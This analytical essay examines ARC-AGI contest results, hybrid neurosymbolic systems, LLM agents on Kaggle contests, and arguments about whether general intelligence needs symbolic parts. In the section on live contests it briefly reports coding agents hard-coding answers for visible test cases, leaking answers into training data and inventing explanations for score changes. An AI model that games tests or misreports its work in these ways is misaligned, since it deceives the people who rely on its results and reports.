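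In 2026 Nicky Case and Nora Danger took the opposite approach to NVARC and built a program searcher with no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes their system, AlexNot, which looks for the program that best compresses a task's examples. Its score penalises both long programs and errors. In the puzzle above, a program that stored the two outputs would have to list 40 cells, while the rule about dropping and recolouring takes a few short instructions. AlexNot changes its candidate programs at random and keeps the better ones. It uses hand-written pattern detectors to guess which operations are worth trying, a job Chollet wanted a neural network to do.

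AlexNot scored 13.33% on the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.000035 per task, compared with $0.20 for the winning entry of 2025. It could finish all 240 contest tasks in under five minutes, which left enough time to run NVARC's network as well. Together, the two systems scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Case and Danger conclude from this result that neural and symbolic methods work better together than either does alone.

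Compared with NVARC's winning 24.03%, the gain looks like 7.5 points. But that score is for the private tasks, and the leaderboard uses the semi-private ones. NVARC's network has also improved since the contest. The scores that Nguyen and Trinh report are a better baseline:

| System | Score on hidden tasks |
|---|---|
| NVARC, as its developers reported in 2025 | 27.64% |
| NVARC, released version, average of repeated runs | 28.96% |
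| NVARC, released version, as reported later | 29.72% |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53% |
| NVARC after further training, average of five runs | 33.06% |

The real gain is therefore probably between 1.8 and 3.9 points. It is 2.6 points, or about three tasks, over the average of the repeated runs. Some of this may be luck, since Nguyen and Trinh found that the scores of identical NVARC runs have a standard deviation of 1.94 points. NVARC alone would reach 31.53% in about one run in eleven, and the best of five runs would reach it nearly two times in five.

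If AlexNot had solved 13.33% of the hidden tasks independently of NVARC, it would have added about nine points. It may mostly solve tasks that NVARC can already solve, or it may do worse on the hidden tasks than on the public tasks its designers could study. The joint entry also had to split its two attempts between the two methods.

Nguyen and Trinh gained more by training NVARC's network further on 1,920 real puzzles and scheduling its work better, which raised the average to 33.06%. They also wrote a program that generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 exact rules, but no version of the network trained on these did better than the one trained on real puzzles. AlexNot's strongest result is that a symbolic program can solve some new puzzles at almost no cost, but it provides only weak evidence that adding such a program improves a good network.

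### The 2026 contest

A year later, entrants had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2 under the same hardware limits. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% and received the first Grand Prize.

One of the strongest entries came close to what Chollet had proposed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs several copies of an open LLM, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Each copy writes a program for the puzzle and tests it in its own workspace, and a further stage inspects the solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the leaderboard. The LLM proposes plausible programs, and the Python interpreter runs them exactly. However, Chollet had described a search through combinations of operations from a small special-purpose language, with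 a network helping at each branch, whereas Frieder's agents write whole programs in a general-purpose language and correct a few of them.

A program checker was not enough by itself for a high score. Nguyen and Trinh used the same LLM on the same hardware and gave it a program-checking tool, but scored 56.67%. Frieder attributes the higher score to many separate choices, including how to compress the LLM to fit the hardware, how to share memory among agents, and additional training by reinforcement learning. The 30-point gap between these two hybrids of the same type is much larger than any gain researchers have traced to the symbolic part of a contest entry.

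Better neural networks also explain much of the progress since 2025. The Trelis team already had a Python interpreter, which hasn't changed, but LLMs have become better at finding the rule and writing the right program. Small networks have improved as well. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the leaderboard, more than AlexNot and NVARC combined.

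### Frontier models without contest limits

Companies with no limit on hardware passed these scores earlier. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at $200 per task. A year later, ARC Prize (2025) listed ARC-AGI-2 scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system from the startup Poetiq that repeatedly checks and improves an LLM's answers. By March 2026, The Decoder described both versions of the benchmark as effectively saturated, largely because of software built around the models.

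Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) describes an agent that lets an LLM write and run Python as it works. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent scored 85.28% on the public tasks. It also raised the score of GPT-5.2 by 10 points and that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 20 points, compared with the same models reasoning without code. Symbolica sells the framework and reported these figures itself, but because the comparisons hold the LLM fixed, they are among the clearest evidence that running code helped on ARC-AGI-2.

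A system can do well on ARC puzzles by stating rules in plain English rather than as exact programs. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, describes a method in which an LLM proposes many solutions, tests them on the examples and revises the best. A version that wrote Python functions scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. A later version that wrote plain English instructions scored 79.6%, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a record at the time. LLMs had improved a lot in between, so the higher score doesn't show that English works better than Python.

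### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the organisers released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small video games. At each step, the system receives a 64-by-64 grid and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the system needs on each level with the number needed by people who are new to the game. A score of 100% means the system finished every level at least as efficiently as those people did.

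Every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched, and GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.78% by July. Much of the difficulty turned out to be memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories tripled its scores. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

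ARC Prize now reports results for two kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
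| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Tufa Labs won the contest, which limits hardware, with a score of 72.56%. It had also won the first mid-year prize, with a small LLM that writes and runs Python. Frieder's agents take a few actions at a time to test guesses about a game, and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The agents scored 75.56% on the leaderboard, which uses different games from the final ranking.

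Schema, from the company Impossible Research, is the most thoroughly symbolic approach. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an LLM writes each game's rules as a program, corrects the program when its predictions don't match what happened, and uses it to plan moves before playing them. The program is an explicit world model of the kind that Belle and Marcus call for. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Schema and 95.35% with it.

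Not all of that difference comes from the programs. OpenAI's memory settings alone tripled the same model's scores, and Schema's procedure reran low-scoring games and kept the better result. Schema's developers could also study the public games. The programs could still account for much of the 82-point gain. A few months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter that, according to ARC Prize, only manages the model's memory. An explicit program of the rules may have greatly helped the July models without being necessary for the December ones.

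## What a competition win shows about general intelligence

When a team from NVIDIA won the 2025 ARC Prize contest, NVIDIA announced a win in an "Artificial General Intelligence Competition". The network had solved fewer than a quarter of the puzzles, after its developers had trained it on millions of similar ones. Arguments for hybrid systems sometimes make the same leap from winning contests to general intelligence. Written out in full, the inference is:

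1. Hybrid systems win competitions.
2. They win because they combine different kinds of method.
3. No system without the combination could do as well.
4. General intelligence means doing well on every kind of task, so it requires a hybrid.

Hybrids win many competitions, but not all. Boosted trees alone won the M5 forecasting contest, NVIDIA's ARC entry solved its puzzles without a symbolic component, and a language model with no reported tools got full marks at the 2026 mathematics olympiad. The inference from competition wins to general intelligence is weaker than the claim that hybrids often win.

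### Rules select winners

The winner of a contest is the best entry that its rules allow. Programs in the 2026 ARC contests ran without internet access, which ruled out models available only through their companies' servers. Each ARC-AGI-2 entry had four L4 graphics processors for twelve hours, or about twelve processor-minutes for each of 240 tasks. Each ARC-AGI-3 entry had one larger processor, an RTX PRO 6000, for nine hours.

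The LLM in Frieder's entry has 176 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, they would take about 350 GB, but four L4s have 96 GB of memory in total. Frieder therefore removed parts of the model and stored much of the rest at three bits per weight.

Winning entries are cheap to run. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on that year's contest, the winning program cost $0.20 per task, or about $48 for all 240. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that benchmark at a cost of $26,000. That is more than 500 times the winning program's total cost, though the benchmarks differ.

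The same limits can favour opposite methods in different years. Entrants who had an LLM write programs did badly in 2025 because the LLMs that fitted the hardware were not good enough. A year later, Frieder's program-writing agents were among the best under the same limits. Both results depended on what LLMs of a certain size could do at the time, so neither supports a general conclusion about intelligence, such as whether solving these puzzles requires explicit programs.

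Tight limits can also make a symbolic part more valuable, as they probably did for the Python interpreter in the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize. The limits have a purpose, since Faisal reports that all the winning programs are open source and run offline, but a win under them is evidence of what works with limited resources.

### Removing one part at a time

A contest scores whole entries, so a win doesn't show which parts of the system mattered. Researchers test this with ablation, in which they remove one part, run the system again under the same conditions, and compare the scores.

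The Netflix Prize winners reported something close to an ablation. Adding a network that had learned from the outputs of boosted trees lowered the error of the team's best set of small networks by only about 0.16%. But the winners tied with their rivals on accuracy, so an increase of even 0.0001 in their error would have cost them a million dollars. The trees were probably necessary for the win, although they barely improved the predictions.

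Ablations can mislead when two parts do the same job, as in this invented example:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 80 |
| Without part A | 78 |
| Without part B | 78 |
| Without either | 50 |

A researcher who tests the two parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although together they add 30 points. A researcher can also overestimate a part's importance if designers have tuned everything else around it, because the system does badly without that part but might recover after retuning.

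Even a perfect ablation shows only how much a component matters to one system at one time. Removing Stockfish's handwritten formula would have ruined the engine in 2015 but did almost no harm in 2023, after a neural network had replaced it for evaluating positions. An ablation therefore can't establish the third step of the inference, which also covers systems that nobody has built yet.

### Narrow margins and thousands of entries

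Contests often rank entries by tiny differences. *MLE-World* (2026) describes an extreme case, a Kaggle contest in which 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. A program that scores 0.99996 there ranks at the 87.7th percentile and wins no medal.

In *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, Clark gave AI agents 24 hours to work on past contests from the competition site DrivenData. In a contest to predict who had got flu vaccines, Claude Code closed 93% of the gap between the score of the organisers' simple starting model and the winner's score, but it ranked only 251st of 2,277.

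The more entries a contest has, the more likely it is that luck helped the winner. The 2025 ARC contest had 15,154 entries. The score of NVIDIA's winning program varies between identical runs, with a standard deviation of about two points. If 100 teams had submitted that program, the best score would on average have been almost five points above the mean. Luck alone is unlikely to explain NVIDIA's lead of 7.5 points over the second-placed team, but many winners lead by much less.

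The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of agents. In *MLE-World*'s tests on 17 past contests, an agent called AIDE won gold medals at twice the rate of another agent (11.8% against 5.9%). But AIDE failed more often to produce a valid entry, and its average rank was about ten percentile points lower.

### Who chooses the parts

In most winning hybrids, a person chose the parts. Smyl decided to join a smoothing formula to a neural network for the M4 forecasting contest, and Deotte thought of the different targets that the podcast models should predict. NVIDIA's Kaggle specialists advise competitors to start by training linear models, boosted trees and small networks side by side, then concentrate on whatever suits the data. LightGBM has no way to select itself as the right model for a table of sales. The general skill, which carries over from film ratings to podcasts, was people's ability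 to choose methods that suit the problem.

Before a contest starts, organisers also select a problem, gather the data and decide how to measure success. Clark considers this kind of preparation the bulk of the work at present. LLM agents now make many of the choices that competitors used to make, so their results test general ability better than a win by a blend that a person designed.

### AI agents on past Kaggle contests

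OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) tests such agents on 75 past Kaggle contests involving images, text, tables, sound and other data. The agent receives the data and a task description, trains whatever models it selects, and submits predictions. The benchmark compares these with the original human competitors' entries to determine whether they would have earned a medal.

Teams can earn a medal without winning. In a contest with at least 1,000 teams, the top 10% get at least bronze, and in one with fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% do.

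*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results and lists earlier systems. Because hardware and time limits varied, the table is better evidence of overall progress than of which agent is best.

| Agent | Main LLM | Hours per contest | Contests with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 16.9% |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 29.3% |
| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 43.6% |
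| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 65.3% |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24 | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 | 76.0% |

In its 48-hour run, Pro² Agent earned 57 medals, 19 of them gold, and beat the median human entry in 84% of the contests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks* reports that the agent's 2024 medal rate doubled from 16.9% to 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each contest. If every attempt had had the same independent 16.9% chance of a medal, the agent would have won a medal in 77% of contests. Its successes must therefore have been concentrated in certain contests, while it won no medal in others even with eight attempts.

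The contests in MLE-bench are also over, and many winners have published their methods. OpenAI used a plagiarism detector to compare the agents' entries with top solutions. But Pro² Agent searches the web, so a medal on MLE-bench is weaker evidence of originality than a medal in a live contest.

### Agents in live contests

In March 2026 a competitor from NVIDIA won a round of Kaggle's Playground series by directing the LLMs GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to predict which customers would leave a telecom company. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* reports that the LLMs generated over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments. The winning entry stacked 150 of the resulting models in four levels.

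The overall method came from a person. The LLMs followed the steps that NVIDIA's specialists already used, from exploring the data and training first models to adding columns and stacking. NVIDIA describes the LLMs' contribution mainly as speed, because writing code had been the bottleneck.

*How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal* describes how Lukyanenko finished 93rd of more than 6,000 teams in a contest on predicting geology along an oil or gas well. Agents wrote nearly all the code, and Lukyanenko decided what to try. The agents made basic mistakes. Claude Code repeatedly tried to hard-code answers for the three visible test wells, which Kaggle replaces with hidden ones. Agents also leaked answers into the training data and invented explanations for changes in the score.

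Clark's agents had no such guidance and used models from late 2025. Their final entries ranged from the 13th to the 96th percentile. In a contest on recordings of children's reading exercises, Claude Code submitted a version of its program that overfit the training data and finished 33rd of 37. An earlier version would have come 19th.

### Trees as tools

LLM agents often build boosted trees. In *RelAgent* (2026), agents working on relational data (linked tables) chose CatBoost for 14 of 21 classification tasks, and versions of XGBoost were the next most common choice. This may be partly imitation, since LLMs learn from years of Kaggle write-ups in which trees won. Sometimes the designers limit the options. The agent in *ML-Tool-Bench* (2025) has 61 tools, but its only modelling tools are tree methods and simple linear models.

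The LLM writes a few lines of code that call XGBoost, the library fits the trees, and the agent program feeds the resulting score back to the LLM. The trees remain separate from the LLM, whose weights don't change, and XGBoost fits new trees for the next table.

An LLM could hardly fit gradient-boosted trees without a tool. Fitting 500 trees, each six levels deep, to a table with 50,000 rows and 20 columns takes about three billion additions. An ordinary processor finishes in under a minute. An LLM that wrote out each addition in ten tokens, at 100 tokens a second, would need more than nine years. A person with a pencil would need far longer, and we don't conclude from this that human intelligence is incomplete without trees. An LLM agent that trains trees when they suit the data needs them as a tool, as a statistician does, and for many tables TabPFN would now be a better tool.

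*AgentGA* (2026) compared an agent that writes its own programs with AutoGluon, a hybrid system whose designers decided in advance how to blend trees, networks and other models. The agent ranked higher in 11 of 16 Kaggle contests and lower in five. If the two systems were equally good, the agent would do at least this well about one time in ten, so the count alone is modest evidence. But the agent outranked 71% of the human competitors on average, compared with 58% for AutoGluon, which was strong in several contests and weak in a few.

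### The best reply from defenders of hybrids

Defenders of hybrid systems can answer that a system is still a hybrid when the trees are outside the LLM. Every agent that has won a medal on MLE-bench combines an LLM with a code interpreter, and the combination earned the medal. This is true, but only such a combination could have won, because an agent has to run programs to train models. Mathematics contests are a fairer test because LLMs can enter them without tools, and some have matched the scores of systems that use tools.

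Case and Danger, who built AlexNot, also stress that people can read and verify symbolic reasoning, and that it runs on cheap hardware, which could keep a few companies from controlling AI. They don't want a return to purely symbolic AI. These advantages are good reasons to build hybrids even if a network alone could do the same work.

The strongest evidence for the defenders comes from experiments in which explicit structure made the same LLMs much more effective. Pro² Agent keeps a record of the problems that seem to limit its results, with possible solutions and a confidence b, between 0 and 1, in each. A fixed rule selects the next experiment by

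priority = b / (N + 1)

where N is the number of earlier experiments on the same problem. A solution with a confidence of 0.8 has a priority of only 0.2 after three such experiments, so a solution to an untouched problem with a confidence of 0.5 goes first. The program raises the confidence when an experiment succeeds and lowers it when one fails.

Chen and colleagues tested the agent with and without this record on 22 of the easier contests, using the same LLMs and tools. With the record, its first complete solution earned a medal in 57.6% of cases. The rate was 28.8% for an agent that only looked up relevant methods and 12.1% for one that started coding directly. The record can't explain the whole gain, because the full agent also ran diagnostic tests on the data before it built a model. But keeping track of hypotheses by fixed rules, which is a symbolic method in the broad sense, probably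 explains much of it.

A stronger LLM can make up for less structure. On PostTrainBench, where agents train small language models to do well on seven tests, Pro² Agent scored 30.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22.0 in an ordinary coding program, but Claude Fable 5 scored 41.8 in Claude Code, which doesn't keep the kind of record Pro² Agent does. The Gemini and Claude runs each had ten hours on a faster processor, while Pro² Agent had 24 hours.

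## The argument that general intelligence needs symbolic parts

Anyone who can understand the sentence "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this property of thought systematicity. They explained it by supposing that thoughts have parts, which the mind rearranges by rules. They argued that the neural networks of the time had no comparable parts or rules, so a network could learn to process one sentence but not the other.

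Gary Marcus turned this criticism into a case for hybrid systems in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) and *The Next Decade in AI*, and Belle and Marcus have recently renewed it. Chollet's case for program synthesis on ARC puzzles is a close relative. Step by step, the argument is:

1. General intelligence requires applying rules to any case they cover, including cases unlike any seen before.
2. Neural networks that learn from examples do not do this reliably.
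3. Symbolic systems do it by construction.
4. Larger networks and more data will not change this.

So a generally intelligent system must have symbolic operations built in.

These premises don't establish that general intelligence needs symbolic parts. Marcus calls symbol manipulation the only machinery known so far that handles abstract knowledge reliably, but there may be other ways to do this that no one has found yet.

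### Binding variables to values

Ordinary software follows rules reliably, and Marcus traces this to four ideas from school algebra. A variable is a placeholder, such as x. An instance is something it can stand for, such as 3. A binding ties the two together for the moment, and an operation, such as adding 2, then applies to whatever the variable stands for. The same machinery works on language:

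```
Rule:        If X gives Z to Y, then Y has Z.
Sentence:    Ann gave Ben the book.
Bindings:    X = Ann, Y = Ben, Z = the book
Conclusion:  Ben has the book.
```

"Ben gave Ann the book" contains the same words but produces the bindings X = Ben and Y = Ann, so Ann now has the book. A system that registered only Ann, Ben, a book and an act of giving could not tell the two sentences apart. The rule also works for names nobody has used before, because it doesn't mention any particular name.

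The 1990s network that copied 1111 as 1110 had no such placeholder. A person would describe its task with one rule, that output digit i equals input digit i, for every i. But the network had separate weights for each position, and its training program changed each weight by

change in w = −η × (error signal) × (input)

where η is the learning rate and the input is the number that the weight multiplies. The last digit of every training example was 0, so the weights attached to it never changed and kept their random starting values. Meanwhile the last output learned to be 0 whatever came in. Marcus found that adding layers or units didn't help.

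An LLM avoids this problem because its designers make it apply the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about copying an early symbol also applies to a late one. Image networks have a similar constraint, called convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in a picture. Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022), cites convolution as evidence that built-in structure makes learning more efficient. Convolution is good evidence for that, but it isn't symbolic.

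### How well people follow rules

People have general intelligence even though they make mistakes when applying rules, so general intelligence doesn't require applying every rule without error. The AAAI panel notes that reasoning with guarantees is hard for humans, which is a good reason to build programs that do it for them.

In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught 25 people an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. After studying 14 examples, people answered according to the rules 80.7% of the time.

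In a 2025 essay, *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus granted that many people fail at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks. But he argued that people invented computers for just this reason, and that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That may be a sensible engineering goal, but it goes beyond what people can do, so it can't support a claim about what human-level intelligence requires.

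The human evidence better fits a more modest version of the premise, that people can grasp a rule and extend it to new cases, even if they make mistakes when applying it. Marcus cites a 1999 experiment in which seven-month-old infants heard syllables in an ABB pattern, such as "la ta ta", and later recognised the pattern in entirely different syllables. Later work found a similar ability in newborns. Honeybees also seem able to work out the sun's path under lighting they have never experienced.

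These results suggest that some ability to generalise is very old and basic. But noticing that the last two sounds match requires a much simpler mechanism than logic or algebra. Other researchers also soon published neural networks that they said reproduced the infants' behaviour.

In this version, a fair test measures whether a network extends rules about as well as people do, with the aids that people use. People can use pencil and paper to multiply two large numbers, so a network should be allowed to write out its steps.

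### The Tower of Hanoi

The dispute over whether networks can do this has centred on an old puzzle. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and puts the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

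M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 31 moves with five disks, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number. The rule for solving it is the same at every size, so the puzzle can be used to test whether a system knows the rule or has only seen similar cases.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models from early 2025 on this puzzle and three others. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The models began to fail at around eight disks, and their accuracy fell to almost zero with more. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became too hard for them.

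The most damaging result for the models was that they failed at about the same problem size as before even when the researchers put the algorithm in the prompt, which left them only the steps to carry out.

Critics had two main objections. One was that the models had run out of room to write their answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several of the same or similar models did very well on 15 disks when asked for a short program that prints the moves. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have been impossible, because at ten tokens (pieces of text) per move they would need about 330,000 tokens, and Apple's limit was 64,000. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain the failures there. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later gave models enough room that no answer was cut off, and concluded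 that length was not the main constraint.

The other objection was about a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of Apple's versions had no solution, because six or more pairs can never get across in a boat that holds three. This was a mistake, but the models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. Apple's researchers answered both objections in a revised version of their paper, which leaves out the largest puzzles.

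Marcus dismisses the best-known reply as an AI-generated joke full of errors, but the test with the program doesn't depend on who wrote the reply, because anyone can repeat it. A better reason for caution is that many textbooks include programs for this puzzle, so a model may reproduce one without working anything out. Even so, a model that can write the correct program but makes mistakes when it carries out the steps itself resembles a person who knows the rule but loses track of the disks.

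### Why long solutions fail

A sudden collapse in accuracy doesn't require a sudden loss of understanding. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) attributes the limits of step-by-step models on such puzzles partly to the length of the solution, because errors compound. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves n disks with probability p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1:

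| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right in the Tower of Hanoi solves the puzzle almost every time with five disks but nearly always fails with twelve, because twelve disks take at least 4,095 moves. A correct symbolic program gets every move right for as long as the computer runs.

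A constant rate of small slips does not fully explain these failures, however. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake within 50 moves on the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks, but got through more than 100 moves with ten. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come equally early in both. The model also made 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in the river puzzle. The researchers suspect that large river puzzles are rare on the web, so the model saw few of them in training. That explanation supports the claim that networks depend on familiar cases more than people do.

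Researchers have since found a way to make the slips almost disappear. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small LLM, GPT-4.1 mini, solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the LLM produced a single move from the current position and a written statement of the strategy. An ordinary program repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead. If a single answer is right 99% of the time, the chance that a wrong answer gets three votes ahead first is at most about

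(0.01 / 0.99)³ ≈ 0.000001

or one in a million. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

This is a hybrid in the broad sense, since a conventional program passed on the positions and counted the votes, and people had divided the task into single moves. But the network chose every move, in a solution thousands of times longer than those on which the models in Apple's study had failed. Unreliable execution doesn't have to be a permanent limit on what networks can do, because repetition can reduce the errors, though it takes much more computing than a ten-line program would.

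### A robot with a planner

A robot playing the Tower of Hanoi must also see and grasp the pieces. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm on the puzzle, using blocks instead of disks. The paper compared two versions of π0, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements, with a hybrid that uses a symbolic planner.

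The hybrid combines all three kinds of method. A neural network detects the blocks in the camera images, boosted trees estimate their positions in space, and a classical planning program works out the moves. Other neural networks control the arm. The researchers trained the hybrid on 50 demonstrations of simple stacking, none of which showed the puzzle being solved. People labelled the states in these demonstrations, and a solver used them to work out the planner's rules. The networks in the comparison learned from 300 demonstrations, half of which were complete solutions.

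One version of π0 received only the instruction to play the puzzle, while the other received a correct plan one step at a time. The table compares each system's measured results with those expected from its success rate on a single move if errors were independent. The puzzle takes seven moves with three blocks and 15 with four.

| System | One move | Three blocks, predicted | Three blocks, measured | Four blocks, predicted | Four blocks, measured |
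|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with planner | 99% | 93% | 95% | 86% | 78% |
| π0, whole task | 87% | 38% | 34% | 12% | 0% |
| π0, correct plan supplied | 60% | 3% | 0% | 0.04% | 0% |

The difference on single moves predicts almost exactly the gap between 95% and 34% on three blocks. Duggan and colleagues also report that the failures came mainly from clumsy movements, not from making moves in the wrong order. The version of π0 with a perfect plan never solved the puzzle, so planning can't have been its main problem. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about reasoning than the headline figures suggest.

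The four-block result is more informative about whether the systems learned rules. Neither network had seen four blocks in training, and both seemed to repeat the routine for three, carrying the first block to the wrong platform. One of them did so even though its instructions named the right platform. Marcus describes this failure, in which a network learns a familiar sequence instead of the rule behind it. The hybrid had not seen four-block puzzles in training either, but it solved 78% of them.

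However, π0 is a single model, and the comparison may have disadvantaged it slightly because its standard training program applied a conversion intended for a different form of data. The researchers found that turning the conversion off did not change the overall pattern.

They also tested whether general-purpose networks could do the planning. Given pictures of the start and the goal, GPT-5 wrote an optimal plan in 84% of 50 trials and an invalid one in the rest. Two much smaller models never produced a valid plan. GPT-5 took about a minute per plan, and the classical planner did better. But GPT-5 is a general chatbot that nobody had trained for the task, so its 84% is hardly evidence that networks can't plan.

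As Marcus concedes, the hybrid is also purpose-built. The planning program is general, but the rest of the system can only pick up blocks and put them down. A designer who builds in those moves has already solved part of the problem.

Newer experiments confirm the practical advantage. In *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, describes a scene in symbols and a search program finds the plan. On the Tower of Hanoi and several other tasks, this did far better than having the model plan directly. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a similar setup in two simulated household environments and reports success rates of 94.5% to 99.5% in one and 90.3% to 97.8% in the other. Small models with a planner were more reliable there than much larger models without one. In all these environments, though, someone could write down what each action does.

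### Rules, their exceptions and Cyc

Symbolic systems apply their rules to any case by construction, but this guarantee covers only the symbols. Marcus gives the example of a processor instruction that shifts digits to the left, which works on digits it has never handled before, with no training. Whether the symbols match the world is a separate problem, which researchers call grounding. The robot with the planner failed on 22% of its four-block puzzles, probably because it misjudged positions or dropped blocks, since a classical planner with correct rules doesn't make mistakes in so small a puzzle.

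Many everyday rules also have exceptions. Marcus gives an example of the abstract knowledge he thinks AI needs: if you break a bottle that contains a liquid, some of the liquid will probably escape, other things being equal. A child can apply this rule, but "other things being equal" covers many exceptions. The liquid may be frozen, the bottle may be inside a sealed bag, or only the neck may have broken. A program that applies the rule to every bottle will sometimes be wrong, and there are too many exceptions to list them all.

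Cyc, the common-sense project, is the largest test of this approach. It inspired Google's Knowledge Graph, a store of more than 500 billion facts. But Cyc's rules about love and smiling have exceptions too. Leslie Kaelbling told Scientific American that symbolic knowledge helps a system reuse what it knows in a new situation, but makes it less accurate where rules have many exceptions. Kaelbling considers turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea".

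An LLM might supply the missing flexibility by translating ordinary language into Cyc's formal language. Marcus and Cyc's founder, Doug Lenat, tried this with GPT-3 for a 2023 paper. They asked it to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. GPT-3's translation looked right at first, but in it the date, not the person, touched the object. A reasoning program that received this translation would have made valid inferences from a premise that made no sense.

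Current LLMs write in formal languages far better than GPT-3 did, as their proofs in Lean show. But the symbolic engine was always exact, so this kind of hybrid began to work because the network improved.

In his 2020 essay, Marcus calls symbolic operations a partial solution, because they provide no way of learning. The evidence from Cyc therefore doesn't count against hybrids. It does show that a system can have rules and still fail to apply them sensibly, which weakens the contrast with neural networks.

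### Can networks learn to handle rules?

Leah Hoffmann's *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Marcus, briefly explains why scale should not help. The explanation distinguishes a list of all the even numbers from the idea of an even number. In this view, neural networks only ever approximate the list, and more examples lengthen it without giving the networks the idea.

Some of the failures that Marcus used as evidence have since disappeared. In 2020 he gave GPT-2 a story in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, and it wrote that there were now seventeen. In 2022 he pointed out that Minerva, then among the best mathematical models, struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. Current LLMs count the frogs correctly, and they multiply four-digit numbers by writing out the steps. Such failures are therefore poor evidence of a permanent limit, though the remaining ones may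 not all disappear.

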